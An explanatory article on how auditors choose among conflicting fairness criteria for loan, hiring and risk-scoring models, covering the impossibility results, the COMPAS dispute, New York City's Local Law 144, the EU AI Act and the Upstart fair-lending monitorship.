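# Choosing the fairness criterion for a third-party audit when stakeholders disagree

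## Why the choice of criterion decides an audit's result

A fairness audit tests whether a model that makes or informs decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or who stays in jail before trial, treats them fairly. The auditor needs a fairness criterion, a stated condition that the model's outputs must meet across groups or individuals to count as fair. Researchers have proposed many criteria, and several of the best known conflict, so a model can pass one and fail another. The stakeholders (the company that builds or uses the model, the regulator, and the people its decisions affect) often favour different criteria. Somebody therefore has to choose before the testing begins. They can follow a statute or contract, reason from the model's purpose, ask the stakeholders or a panel of experts, or combine their conflicting answers under a formal rule.

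### What a third-party audit is

An audit compares a system's behavior with a stated expectation. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, sort audits by who carries them out, as other industries do. A company runs a first-party audit on its own product. A customer, or someone the customer hires, runs a second-party audit, usually to check that a supplier has kept to a contract. An independent body runs a third-party audit, typically against standards fixed in advance.

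The term "third-party audit" is used loosely. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field that identified 189 organisations, reserves "third-party" for auditors who have no contract with the company they examine, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) also excludes anyone that company hires. But according to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), most third-party algorithmic audits are done by a separate organisation that the audited company pays. When pymetrics, which sells software for screening job candidates, promoted a study of its product as a third-party audit, researchers objected in an open letter that the company had funded the study and that several of its employees were co-authors. For choosing a criterion, the useful meaning is a test by a body independent of both the system's developer and its user, since either may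 have reason to prefer a particular result.

A developer's staff can see the code and the data, and they are well placed to fix the problems their own tests find. But they usually keep the results private, and they also decide what to look for. Raji and colleagues argue that internal audits tend to follow the concerns of regulators and customers, because that is where the legal risk lies. A firm that builds policing software, for example, attends to the police who buy it, although the residents of the policed district may want something else. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that outside auditors define their own metrics and criteria instead of validating the ones a company has already picked. It is about the safety of the most capable AI systems, but the reasoning applies at least as strongly to fairness, where the choice of metric can reverse the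 finding.

An external auditor also has less freedom to leave the criterion unspecified. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) argues that an external audit has to end in a determination, such as pass or fail, if anyone is to act on it. To reach one, the auditor must name a criterion and a tolerance, meaning the largest disparity that still passes.

### The main criteria

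In this example, a model approves or rejects loan applications. D = 1 means the model approves the application, Y = 1 means the applicant would repay, and G is the applicant's group, A or B. A group's base rate p is the share of its members who would repay.

Demographic parity holds when each group receives the favourable decision at the same rate:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

Auditors often report departures from demographic parity as an impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by that of a comparison group, usually the group with the highest approval rate. The formula does not use repayment data.

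Equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced, compares like with like by outcome. Repayers must have the same chance of approval in both groups, and so must non-repayers:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and y = 0

This probability is the true positive rate for y = 1 and the false positive rate (FPR) for y = 0. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of repayers the model rejects, so it equals one minus the true positive rate. Hardt and colleagues also proposed a weaker version, equal opportunity, that covers only repayers.

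Predictive parity turns the conditional probability around. Among the people the model approves, the same share must repay in each group:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value (PPV). Some writers, including Benger and Ligett (2026) in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, use "predictive parity" for a stricter condition, which also requires the share of would-be repayers among the rejected to match across groups. An auditor who writes "predictive parity" into a contract should state which definition applies, because the two rule out different things.

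Calibration within groups applies to a score S rather than to a yes-or-no decision. A score of 0.7 should correspond to a 70% repayment rate in group A and in group B alike:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) = s, for every score s

A perfectly calibrated score will generally fail predictive parity once a lender applies a single cut-off to it, as Benger and Ligett stress, although the two criteria sound alike. This happens because the cut-off groups together everyone above it, whatever their score. If the approved members of one group cluster around a score of 0.9 and those of the other around 0.6, they will repay at different rates even though every score is right.

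Two further criteria concern individuals. Individual fairness requires that a model treat similar people similarly, but it doesn't define similarity, and Hardt and colleagues remark that a suitable measure can be difficult to find in practice. Counterfactual fairness requires that a person would have received the same decision had they belonged to the other group, with everything that group membership influences changed accordingly. To test this, an auditor needs a causal account of how membership affects income, education and other characteristics, which the data alone cannot supply. Hardt and colleagues show this with two imaginary worlds. In one, the most accurate score draws directly on group membership. In the other, it draws only on something like wealth, which happens to differ between the groups. The joint statistics of group, outcome and score are identical in both worlds, so no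 test built from those three quantities, including the four group criteria above, can distinguish them.

### One loan model, three verdicts

Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 applicants each, and 600 in A and 300 in B would repay. Suppose also that the model approves 80% of repayers and 20% of non-repayers in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 600 | 300 |
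| Repayers approved | 480 | 240 |
| Non-repayers approved | 80 | 140 |
| Total approved | 560 | 380 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 86% | 63% |

An auditor who tests for equalized odds will pass this model, and without any need for a tolerance, since the rates match exactly. An auditor who tests for demographic parity will fail it. The impact ratio is 380/560, or 0.68, well below the 0.8 that the four-fifths rule in American employment practice treats as a warning line. Predictive parity fails too, with 86% of approved applicants repaying in A against 63% in B. (So does calibration, if one reads "approved" as a score with a single meaning.)

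The model appears too strict with group B when judged by approval rates, but too lenient when judged by repayment among approved applicants. A lender that tried to correct one of these two failures would usually make the other worse.

### Why the criteria conflict

It is tempting to blame the model and hope that a better one would satisfy everybody. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why this hope usually fails, using an identity that holds for any yes-or-no classifier. In a group of n applicants, the model approves (1 − FNR) × p × n repayers. If a share PPV of all approved applicants repay, then for every approved repayer there are (1 − PPV)/PPV approved non-repayers. Multiplying the two gives the number of non-repayers who get a loan. Dividing that by the number of non-repayers in the group, (1 − p) × n, gives the false positive rate:

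FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

In the loan example, the false positive rate is 1.5 × 0.167 × 0.8 = 0.20 in group A and 0.429 × 0.583 × 0.8 = 0.20 in group B, which matches the table. The first factor depends only on the base rate and is 3.5 times as large in A as in B. For both error rates to be equal across groups, the second factor must be 3.5 times as large in B as in A, which means PPV is lower in B.

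Suppose the lender instead equalizes PPV, requiring that 86% of approved applicants repay in both groups, and still approves 80% of repayers. In B it can then approve 240 repayers but only 40 non-repayers. B's false positive rate drops to 5.7% while A's stays at 20%, which violates equalized odds. Approvals in B fall to 280, which lowers the impact ratio to 0.50. Under the identity, equal PPV and equalized odds can both hold here only if the model never approves a non-repayer. PPV is then 100% and the false positive rate is zero in both groups, whatever the base rates.

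Demographic parity and equalized odds can both hold only if the two groups have equal base rates or the model approves repayers and non-repayers equally often, which would make it no better than chance at identifying repayers. A group's approval rate is p times its true positive rate plus (1 − p) times its false positive rate, where p is the group's base rate. Under equalized odds, the true and false positive rates are the same in both groups, so the gap in approval rates equals the gap in base rates multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates. Here that gap is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, with approval rates of 56% and 38%.

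Demographic parity can coexist with predictive parity in the narrow sense of equal PPV, but other measures then differ between the groups. Suppose the lender approves 300 applicants from each group, and 240 in each group repay. Approval rates match at 30% and PPV matches at 80%. But the lender has approved two-fifths of the applicants who would repay in A and four-fifths of those in B. About half of the rejected applicants in A would have repaid, compared with 9% in B. This outcome fails Benger and Ligett's stricter definition of predictive parity.

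*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a parallel result for scores. It considers three conditions: calibration within groups, balance for the positive class, and balance for the negative class. Balance for the positive class means that people who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups, and balance for the negative class means the same for people who do not have it. These two balance conditions correspond to equal error rates for decisions. A risk score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. With equal base rates, a score that gives everyone the base rate meets all three, although it carries no information about anyone. With perfect prediction, every applicant gets a correct score of 0 or 1. The paper also proves that a score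 can come close to meeting all three conditions only near one of these two cases. The proof does not depend on how the score was produced, so a loan officer who assigned risks by hand would face the same limit.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) shows how large the effect can be, using a calibrated score and two groups with fairly ordinary base rates of 50% and 30%. With a common cut-off of 0.50, the groups have similar positive predictive values (PPVs), at 73.1% and 68.5%, but their false positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%, and their false negative rates are 28.2% and 52.6%. Lowering the second group's cut-off to 0.30 brings its false positive rate to 26.9% and its false negative rate to 26.6%, nearly level with the first group's. But two people with the same score can then receive different decisions if they belong to different groups, and by Chouldechova's identity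 the second group's PPV falls to about 54%.

### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict became public in 2016, over a tool called COMPAS. Northpointe sold it to American courts and jails, where it scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. The investigative newsroom ProPublica obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 through a public records request, and matched them with later arrests. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts scores of 5 and above as higher risk and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. "Positive" here means a label of higher risk, so a false positive harms the person labeled, whereas in the loan example it gave someone a loan.

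| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Non-reoffenders labelled higher risk (FPR) | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| Reoffenders labelled low risk (FNR) | 27.99% | 47.72% |
| Reoffended, among those labelled higher risk (PPV) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica relied on the middle two rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be labeled higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were far more likely to have been rated low risk. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

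Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected that conclusion and cited the last row, which showed that a higher-risk label meant about the same thing for both groups. The company also argued that the tool was about equally accurate for both groups, which it called accuracy equity. One common measure of accuracy is how often the tool gives a defendant who reoffends a higher score than one who does not. ProPublica had found almost no difference on this measure (62.5% for white defendants and 62.3% for Black defendants), and an earlier Northpointe study had reported 69% and 67%. Other critics of ProPublica's analysis argued that calibration was the right test and showed that COMPAS met it.

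Both sides calculated correctly. ProPublica's counts satisfy Chouldechova's identity, and they can be used to calculate how much of the gap in false positive rates the base rates would produce alone. If the tool had given white defendants the same PPV and false negative rate as Black defendants, their false positive rate would have been about 27%, still far below the 45% for Black defendants. The choice of cut-off doesn't explain the gap either, because Chouldechova found that the imbalance in error rates persisted across the whole range of cut-offs. Predictive parity held approximately for cut-offs of 4 and above, but PPVs of 63% and 59% count as parity only if the auditor's tolerance is at least four points.

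*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that an error in assembling the data set inflated the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error substantially affects predictive values but has little impact on false positive and false negative rates, so correcting it changes ProPublica's main figures less than the opposing PPV figures.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) objects that a group's false positive rate is a poor guide to how well the group fares, because it depends heavily on how risk is distributed within the group. If more people at very low risk enter the system and the tool labels them all correctly, the rate falls, but nobody who was wrongly labelled is better off. Less accurate predictions can sometimes lower the rate too. This is a serious objection to treating equal false positive rates as a goal in themselves, but it does not show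 that unequal rates are harmless. Chouldechova considered a simple sentencing policy in which a high-risk label brings the longer of two penalties. Among people who will not reoffend, the expected difference in penalty between the groups is then the gap between the two penalties multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures and penalties twelve months apart, among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants.

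### What each party stands to gain or lose

An applicant who would repay a loan cares most about the chance of getting it. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) similarly notes that, in hiring, a qualified applicant may care most about the true positive rate and the firm about the positive predictive value. Equalized odds protects creditworthy applicants in group B from being turned down more often than those in group A. It does not address why fewer people in B are creditworthy, and a group that attributes this difference to past exclusion may see little fairness in a criterion that takes it as given.

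Demographic parity addresses that complaint, but its effects depend on how the lender meets it. If the lender raises approvals in B to 560, at least 260 of those loans will go to people who do not repay, and a default hurts the borrower as well as the bank. If it cuts approvals in A to 380, at least 100 of the 480 creditworthy applicants the model now approves there will lose their loans, and nobody in B will gain one. Hardt and colleagues add that a lender could meet the criterion by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the approval rates match. Defenders of demographic parity can answer that it is the only one of the four group criteria that does not rely on recorded outcomes, which is a strength wherever the records are distorted.

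The choice of criterion affects the lender's profit. Hardt and colleagues calculated this effect using a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, for a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers do not default. A single cut-off for everyone yielded 99.3% of the maximum possible profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Equalized odds cost so much because the lender has to classify every group as poorly as the one it predicts worst, which also made loans slightly harder to get for reliable borrowers in all groups. The data are old and count a default on any account, not just on the new loan, so the ordering is more informative than the exact percentages. Hardt and colleagues regard part of the cost as a merit because, under equal opportunity, the lender pays for its own poor predictions about a group and can invest in better ones, which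 the applicants cannot do.

A company can have reasons beyond self-interest to prefer predictive parity or calibration. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) describes predictive-value criteria as reflecting the decision-maker's viewpoint, since they group people by the decision rather than by what they later do. But it also reports the argument in their favour that only the prediction is available when the decision is made. Applicants have an interest in calibration too. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if a given score means different things in different groups, whoever uses the scores has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently according to their group.

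The people a model affects do not all want the same thing either. *Value Cards* (2020), a teaching kit for machine learning, assigns students roles in a case like COMPAS: the defendant wants fewer false positives, community members want fewer false negatives, and the fairness advocate wants a smaller disparity between Black and white defendants. The roles are illustrations, not findings about what such people want, and a resident of a high-crime neighbourhood whose brother is awaiting trial could hold all three views.

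Regulators need a criterion they can check and defend. Demographic parity requires only decisions and group membership, and an outsider can estimate it without seeing inside the model. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) estimated it in simulations with 4 to 100 queries per estimate, and found that more data and computing power improved the estimates more than deeper access did. Predictive parity also requires repayment records, but only for loans the lender made. Equalized odds is the hardest of the three to verify in lending because it depends on whether rejected applicants would have repaid, which the auditor has to estimate.

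## Who has the authority to choose: laws, contracts and independent auditors

An auditor rarely has a free choice of criterion. Some laws specify the measure. Others require a company to test for bias without specifying one, so the company, a standards committee or eventually a court has to choose it. A company and its critics can also sign a contract that lets an auditor they both accept make the choice. New York City's law on hiring software, the European Union's AI Act and the monitoring of Upstart, an American lending platform, are examples of these arrangements. Specifying the measure leaves other decisions open, including how large a disparity is too large and what the company has to do about one.

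### New York City: a measure fixed by law

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced from July 2023, forbids employers from using certain automated tools in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, calls the law the first attempt to create an independent auditing regime for commercial machine learning.

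The law's implementing rules, in the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), require every audit to report impact ratios. For a tool that selects candidates or sorts them into classes, the calculation is:

impact ratio = selection rate of a category / selection rate of the most selected category

Many tools only produce a score, and a recruiter then decides how far down the list to go. For these the rule uses a scoring rate, which is the share of a category whose scores lie above the median of the whole sample:

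impact ratio = scoring rate of a category / scoring rate of the highest-scoring category

The auditor calculates impact ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. In the department's example, a résumé-screening tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%), so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84.

Both formulas measure demographic parity, so the auditor needs no records of job performance. However, a tool that picked candidates at random would score very well. These calculations are the minimum under the rule. An auditor who thinks error rates matter can report them too, but employers don't have to pay for the extra work.

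The department published two drafts and held a public hearing on each before settling the final text. Employers, law firms, software vendors and advocacy groups sent comments, and the measure changed as a result. An earlier version compared the groups' average scores (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, *Local Law 144*, 2023). A ratio of averages depends on the scale of the scores. Averages of 40 and 50 give a ratio of 0.80, but if the vendor adds 100 points to every score, the ratio rises to 0.93 even though the candidates and their order are the same. Counting people above the median avoids this problem.

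The median version introduces another problem, because few employers interview the entire top half of their applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, 50 of each score above the median, and the employer interviews the top 20 candidates, of whom 18 are men. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.00 for scores but 0.11 for interviews. Filippi and colleagues, who worked at the auditing company Holistic AI, argue that both the average and the median version can miss bias because neither measures the whole distribution of scores.

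Other changes after the comments affected who could audit and which groups the audit had to count. The second draft barred auditors who worked for, or had a financial interest in, the employer or the vendor. The final rule lets an auditor leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the department's résumé example, Native American women are the only one of the 14 combined categories with an impact ratio below 0.80, at 0.789. They are 17 of the 2,571 people, so the auditor could leave them out. There is a reasonable statistical case for this, because one more selection among the 17 would have raised the ratio above 0.90. The published summary must still give an excluded category's number of applicants and selection rate, along with the auditor's reason for excluding it, so a reader can calculate the missing ratio.

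Even when the formula is fixed, the auditor still has much to decide. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules do not specify whether the audit covers the tool alone, the whole hiring process around it, or some part of that process. A tool can pass an audit on its own even if recruiters favour one group among the candidates it recommends.

### The four-fifths rule

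Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so it does not stop an employer from using a tool with a ratio of 0.30, provided the employer publishes the figure. As *Null Compliance* (2024) reconstructs the reasoning, informed job seekers could avoid biased tools, which would give employers and vendors a reason to use fairer ones.

Readers of these audits still tend to look for 0.80 because of the four-fifths rule, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978 in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The agencies generally see evidence of adverse impact when a group's selection rate falls below four-fifths, or 80%, of the most selected group's rate. By the usual account, the threshold came from a panel advising California's Fair Employment Practice Commission, which settled on 80% in the early 1970s as a compromise between members who wanted 70% and members who wanted 90%.

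An agency uses the rule to decide where to look for discrimination, but the rule does not define it. Under the American doctrine of disparate impact, a practice that is neutral on its face can be unlawful because of its effects, but an employer can defend a test that serves a real business need. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles job discrimination complaints, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb".

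The four-fifths rule is appealing partly because anyone can do the arithmetic. But a ratio of selection rates is not very informative when a tool passes almost everybody. If 98% of one group and 90% of another pass a first screening, the impact ratio is 0.92, well above the 0.8 threshold, yet members of the second group are five times as likely to be rejected.

### Few audits and weak enforcement

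For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only if the tool's output is the sole basis for a decision, outweighs every other criterion, or overrules other conclusions, including human ones. Each employer judges for itself whether its use of the tool meets any of these conditions. Two employers could use identical software and only one of them need an audit. An employer that gave the software's score the same weight as an interview would seem to fall outside the law. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a missing audit is lawful, and the study's title refers to this situation.

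Employers also have reasons not to publish an audit. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year for a single continuing violation, and a discrimination suit can cost far more. A published audit with a poor ratio could help somebody bring such a suit, and no federal body has promised to protect employers who publish. This may be why the published results look so good. *Null Compliance*, by Gerchick and colleagues, collected audits containing 386 impact ratios, of which 96% exceeded 0.80. Employers with worse figures may have changed their tools or decided that the law did not apply to them, but it is impossible to tell which from the published audits.

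By November 2024, after searching for hundreds of hours, Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a report, although more than 98% used applicant tracking software, which often includes automated screening, according to an industry report. The city keeps no central register, and some employers replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address.

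Gerchick and colleagues also found that many audits lacked demographic data for some applicants, and that accounting for those applicants could often put the tools in violation of the four-fifths rule. In the department's résumé example, the calculation leaves out 250 people the tool assessed whose sex or race was unknown. If only 22 of them were Black applicants whom the tool rejected, the impact ratio for Black applicants would fall from 0.84 to just under 0.80.

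In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025 and judged it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's client briefing, summarises the findings. The city department that enforces the law had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department waited for complaints before acting, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, so enforcement may become stricter.

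This record offers little hope that a statutory measure will settle the matter, but most of the failures have little to do with which measure the city chose. If it had chosen equalized odds, employers could have exempted themselves just as easily, and the problem of missing data would have been worse. One clear benefit of the impact ratio was that every auditor had to report the same quantity, so Gerchick and colleagues could combine results from different auditors, tools and years in a single data set.

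### The European Union: a duty to test without a criterion

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, classes software that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 10 requires the provider of such a system to examine its training, validation and testing data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against any it finds. The Act does not define which disparity counts as bias or set a limit on its size. A provider can therefore check for either demographic parity or equal error rates and claim to have complied with Article 10.

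European discrimination law prohibits neutral practices that put a protected group at a particular disadvantage without good justification, but it sets no numerical threshold comparable to the four-fifths rule. Courts judge the size of the disadvantage case by case, which lets them consider context but gives an auditor little guidance before a case has been decided.

The Act's drafters expected technical standards to supply much of the missing detail. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to produce the standards, including one on managing bias, by April 2025, but their committees missed that date. The duties for high-risk systems were originally to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission, citing the late standards, proposed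 to postpone them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit. The postponement would give the committees more time, but it would not add a fairness criterion to the Act.

Until a standard exists, the provider chooses the criterion, usually without an outside check. The Act lets providers of hiring and credit systems assess their own conformity, so it does not require a third-party audit. A deploying company or regulator that wants one has to write the criterion into a contract or request. Standards committees could choose better than a single firm because they pool technical knowledge and publish the outcome. But whether a lender owes applicants equal approval rates or equal error rates is as much a political question as a technical one, and the people applicants might choose to represent them rarely have the time or money to sit on these committees.

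The Act is more helpful to auditors than New York's law in one respect, because it allows providers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. This addresses one cause of the gaps that Gerchick and colleagues found in New York, where auditors can count the people whose race is unknown but can do little about the missing data.

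### Upstart: opposing parties appoint an auditor

Upstart's platform prices and approves personal loans for banks, using machine learning and some unusual data, including where applicants went to college. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that applicants from colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students paid more than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed the report. The Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, said Upstart might be breaking federal lending law. In December 2020 the three signed a contract, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020), and appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as a neutral monitor.

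Under the contract, the monitor consults the parties, looks at Upstart's data, and then chooses whatever tests it reasonably believes are appropriate. It must show the parties its method before running any tests and consider their comments in good faith, but it does not need their consent. It can change the method later on the same terms. If the parties disagree about a report, they have a period to discuss it, after which the monitor makes the final decision. Upstart pays the bill, up to $1.75 million, and the fee cannot depend on the findings.

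This freedom was limited because the parties had already agreed on the legal question: whether the model had an adverse impact on a protected group and, if so, whether there was a less discriminatory alternative that maintained the model's predictiveness. An auditor who believed in equalized odds could hardly have made it the main test. The monitor had the final say over the reports but not over the model. Upstart promised to adopt the monitor's recommendations, but if it refused, the other parties could not ask a court to enforce them. They could only end the agreement, which also released them from their promise not to sue.

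The monitor, Relman Colfax, set out its choice of measures in its second report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2021). For approvals, it used the impact ratio, comparing each group with a control group such as non-Hispanic white applicants. For interest rates, which are not yes-or-no decisions, it divided the difference between the two groups' average rates by the standard deviation across all applicants. A disparity called for further work only if it was both statistically significant (unlikely to be due to chance) and large enough to matter, meaning an impact ratio below 0.90 or a standardised difference in interest rates above 0.30.

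The monitor chose 0.90 as its threshold, rather than the 0.80 used in employment practice, arguing that a fully automated credit model is relatively easy to change and retest, so a lender can look for improvements even when the disparity is fairly small. It is much harder to know whether a substitute for a traditional hiring test would be as good. The higher threshold therefore makes sense as a trigger for a search for improvements, though it would be harsh as a definition of wrongdoing. The monitor stressed that a ratio below 0.90 did not by itself show a violation, and that it was not unusual for a credit model to produce such a disparity for at least one group.

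Courts disagree about whether a disparity must be large as well as statistically significant. The federal appeals court in Boston has held that a plaintiff need only show statistical significance at this stage, while the federal appeals court for the western states also considers whether the disparity matters in practice.

A threshold also prevents small changes from blocking large improvements. In the monitor's hypothetical example, an alternative model raises the impact ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. If no group's disparity may worsen, the lender would have to reject the model. With a threshold of 0.90, the small change for women does not count against the model.

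The monitor did not adjust the disparities for creditworthiness, because that would have assumed that the usual credit criteria could not be improved, which was what it wanted to test. Lenders outside the mortgage market usually do not record race, so the monitor relied on estimates from surnames and addresses. Only Black applicants had an approval ratio below 0.90. The public does not know how far below, because the contract kept Upstart's specific results confidential.

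By the end, Upstart had accepted the 0.90 threshold for its own testing. According to the final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), Upstart had developed a newer method of searching for alternatives, in which a second model detects disparities in the first and pushes it to reduce them. To limit costs, however, Upstart planned to use this method against disparate impact only when the ratio fell below 0.80, and to use an older method between 0.80 and 0.90. The monitor recommended using the new method, if it worked, for every ratio below 0.90.

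Upstart also ran its own test of whether the model over-predicted default for a protected group relative to its comparison group. This test is close to calibration within groups, which a model can meet while approving far fewer people in one group. The monitor agreed that over-prediction would be a serious problem but insisted that correcting it was separate from reducing disparate impact. Upstart accepted this and searched for alternatives when approval disparities were large, even if its predictions were accurate across groups.

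### The dispute over acceptable alternatives

The parties agreed on how to measure the disparity but disagreed about how much accuracy Upstart should give up to reduce it. The test in American law is whether a less discriminatory alternative would still serve the company's legitimate business need. Relman Colfax's third report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022), found no agency or court that had quantified this standard. Federal lending guidance refers to alternatives that serve the need reasonably well or about equally well. Some courts require an "equally effective" alternative, though others have said that "equally effective" does not mean identical.

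Upstart judged its models by their error in predicting both default and early repayment. To estimate this error, it divided its loan data into parts, trained the model on all but one, tested it on the part left out, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. The monitor used the variation in error between parts to calculate an "Uncertainty Interval", the range in which the current model's average error would probably fall if one repeated the exercise on fresh data. The monitor considered an alternative model good enough if its average error lay inside that range. Upstart instead compared the two models on the same parts of the data to see whether the alternative was less accurate.

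An invented example shows how the methods can disagree. Suppose the current model's errors on five parts of the data are 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520, and the alternative's are 5 points higher on every part. The current model averages 500 with a standard error of about 7, so the monitor's range is 493 to 507. The alternative passes the monitor's test because its average of 505 is within that range, but it fails Upstart's comparison because it is worse by 5 points on every part.

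With Upstart's real data the standard error was 10 points, and the monitor would accept an alternative up to 10 points worse. The monitor tried many combinations of variables and settings and found two models worth discussing.

| Compared with Upstart's current model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in prediction error | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Within the monitor's 10-point range | Yes | No |
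| Change in number of accepted loan offers | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Change in expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Both models would have approved more Black applicants. Model 4 would have met the disparity threshold by bringing every group's impact ratio to at least 0.90, but the monitor conducting the audit put accuracy first and would not have recommended it because its error was too high. Model 2 would have reduced disparities less, but it matched the current model at predicting default alone. The monitor would probably have recommended it if Upstart had not replaced the current model before the analysis was finished.

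The monitor had some evidence that small differences in error might not last. In one experiment, an alternative model was 8.9 points worse than the baseline on loans from the same period as the training data, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from a later quarter. The monitor treated this result with caution because the experiment used a simplified version of Upstart's model and information from the later period had leaked into the alternative's design.

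Upstart replied that its business depended on the most accurate predictions possible, since investors would take their money elsewhere if loans underperformed. The third report supports this reply. It says Upstart generally considered a gain of one point enough to justify the cost of updating its model, so the company can fairly say that 4.8 points matter. The profit estimates also support Upstart's position, although they assume that the current model's predictions are exactly right and leave out applicants whom it wrongly turned away.

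Upstart's method shows more reliably which model is more accurate, because it tests both on the same data and so removes the variation they share. The monitor's range, oddly, narrows as the company tests on more parts of the data, even though the company's need for accuracy has not changed. The monitor estimated that the range would narrow to about 5 points with the 15 parts that Upstart normally used. But the monitor was right that the more accurate model is not necessarily the only acceptable one. Developers tune the existing model to do well on the chosen measure of accuracy, so nearly every alternative will score a little worse. If any loss of accuracy rules out an alternative, a lender could run a thorough search every year without ever adopting one.

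Some lenders avoid this kind of dispute by deciding in advance how much accuracy they are willing to lose. The limit might be a 5% fall in a standard accuracy measure, and it is often the same loss they would accept before rebuilding a model for ordinary business reasons. Such a limit answers the question more directly than either side's statistics, because it sets how much accuracy the lender will give up. Upstart and the monitor never agreed on one. Upstart declined the recommendation, and the monitorship ended in March 2024 with the question unresolved.

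### American disparate impact law since 2025

The advocates' bargaining power in 2020 came largely from the disparate impact lawsuit they agreed not to bring. In April 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14281 told federal agencies to give disparate impact enforcement low priority. The EEOC then moved to close its pending disparate impact complaints by the end of September. In November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to remove disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In January 2026 the federal housing department proposed to withdraw its disparate impact regulation.

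These measures differ in legal effect. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. Job applicants and home buyers can therefore still sue, even if the agencies will not sue for them. Such claims are weakest in consumer credit, because the Supreme Court has never ruled on disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and lower courts and agencies have relied heavily on Regulation B and its official commentary. Upstart's contract cites the Fair Housing Act only "if applicable", and the Act would not apply to most personal loans. An advocacy group seeking a similar agreement today would have a much less credible threat to bargain with.

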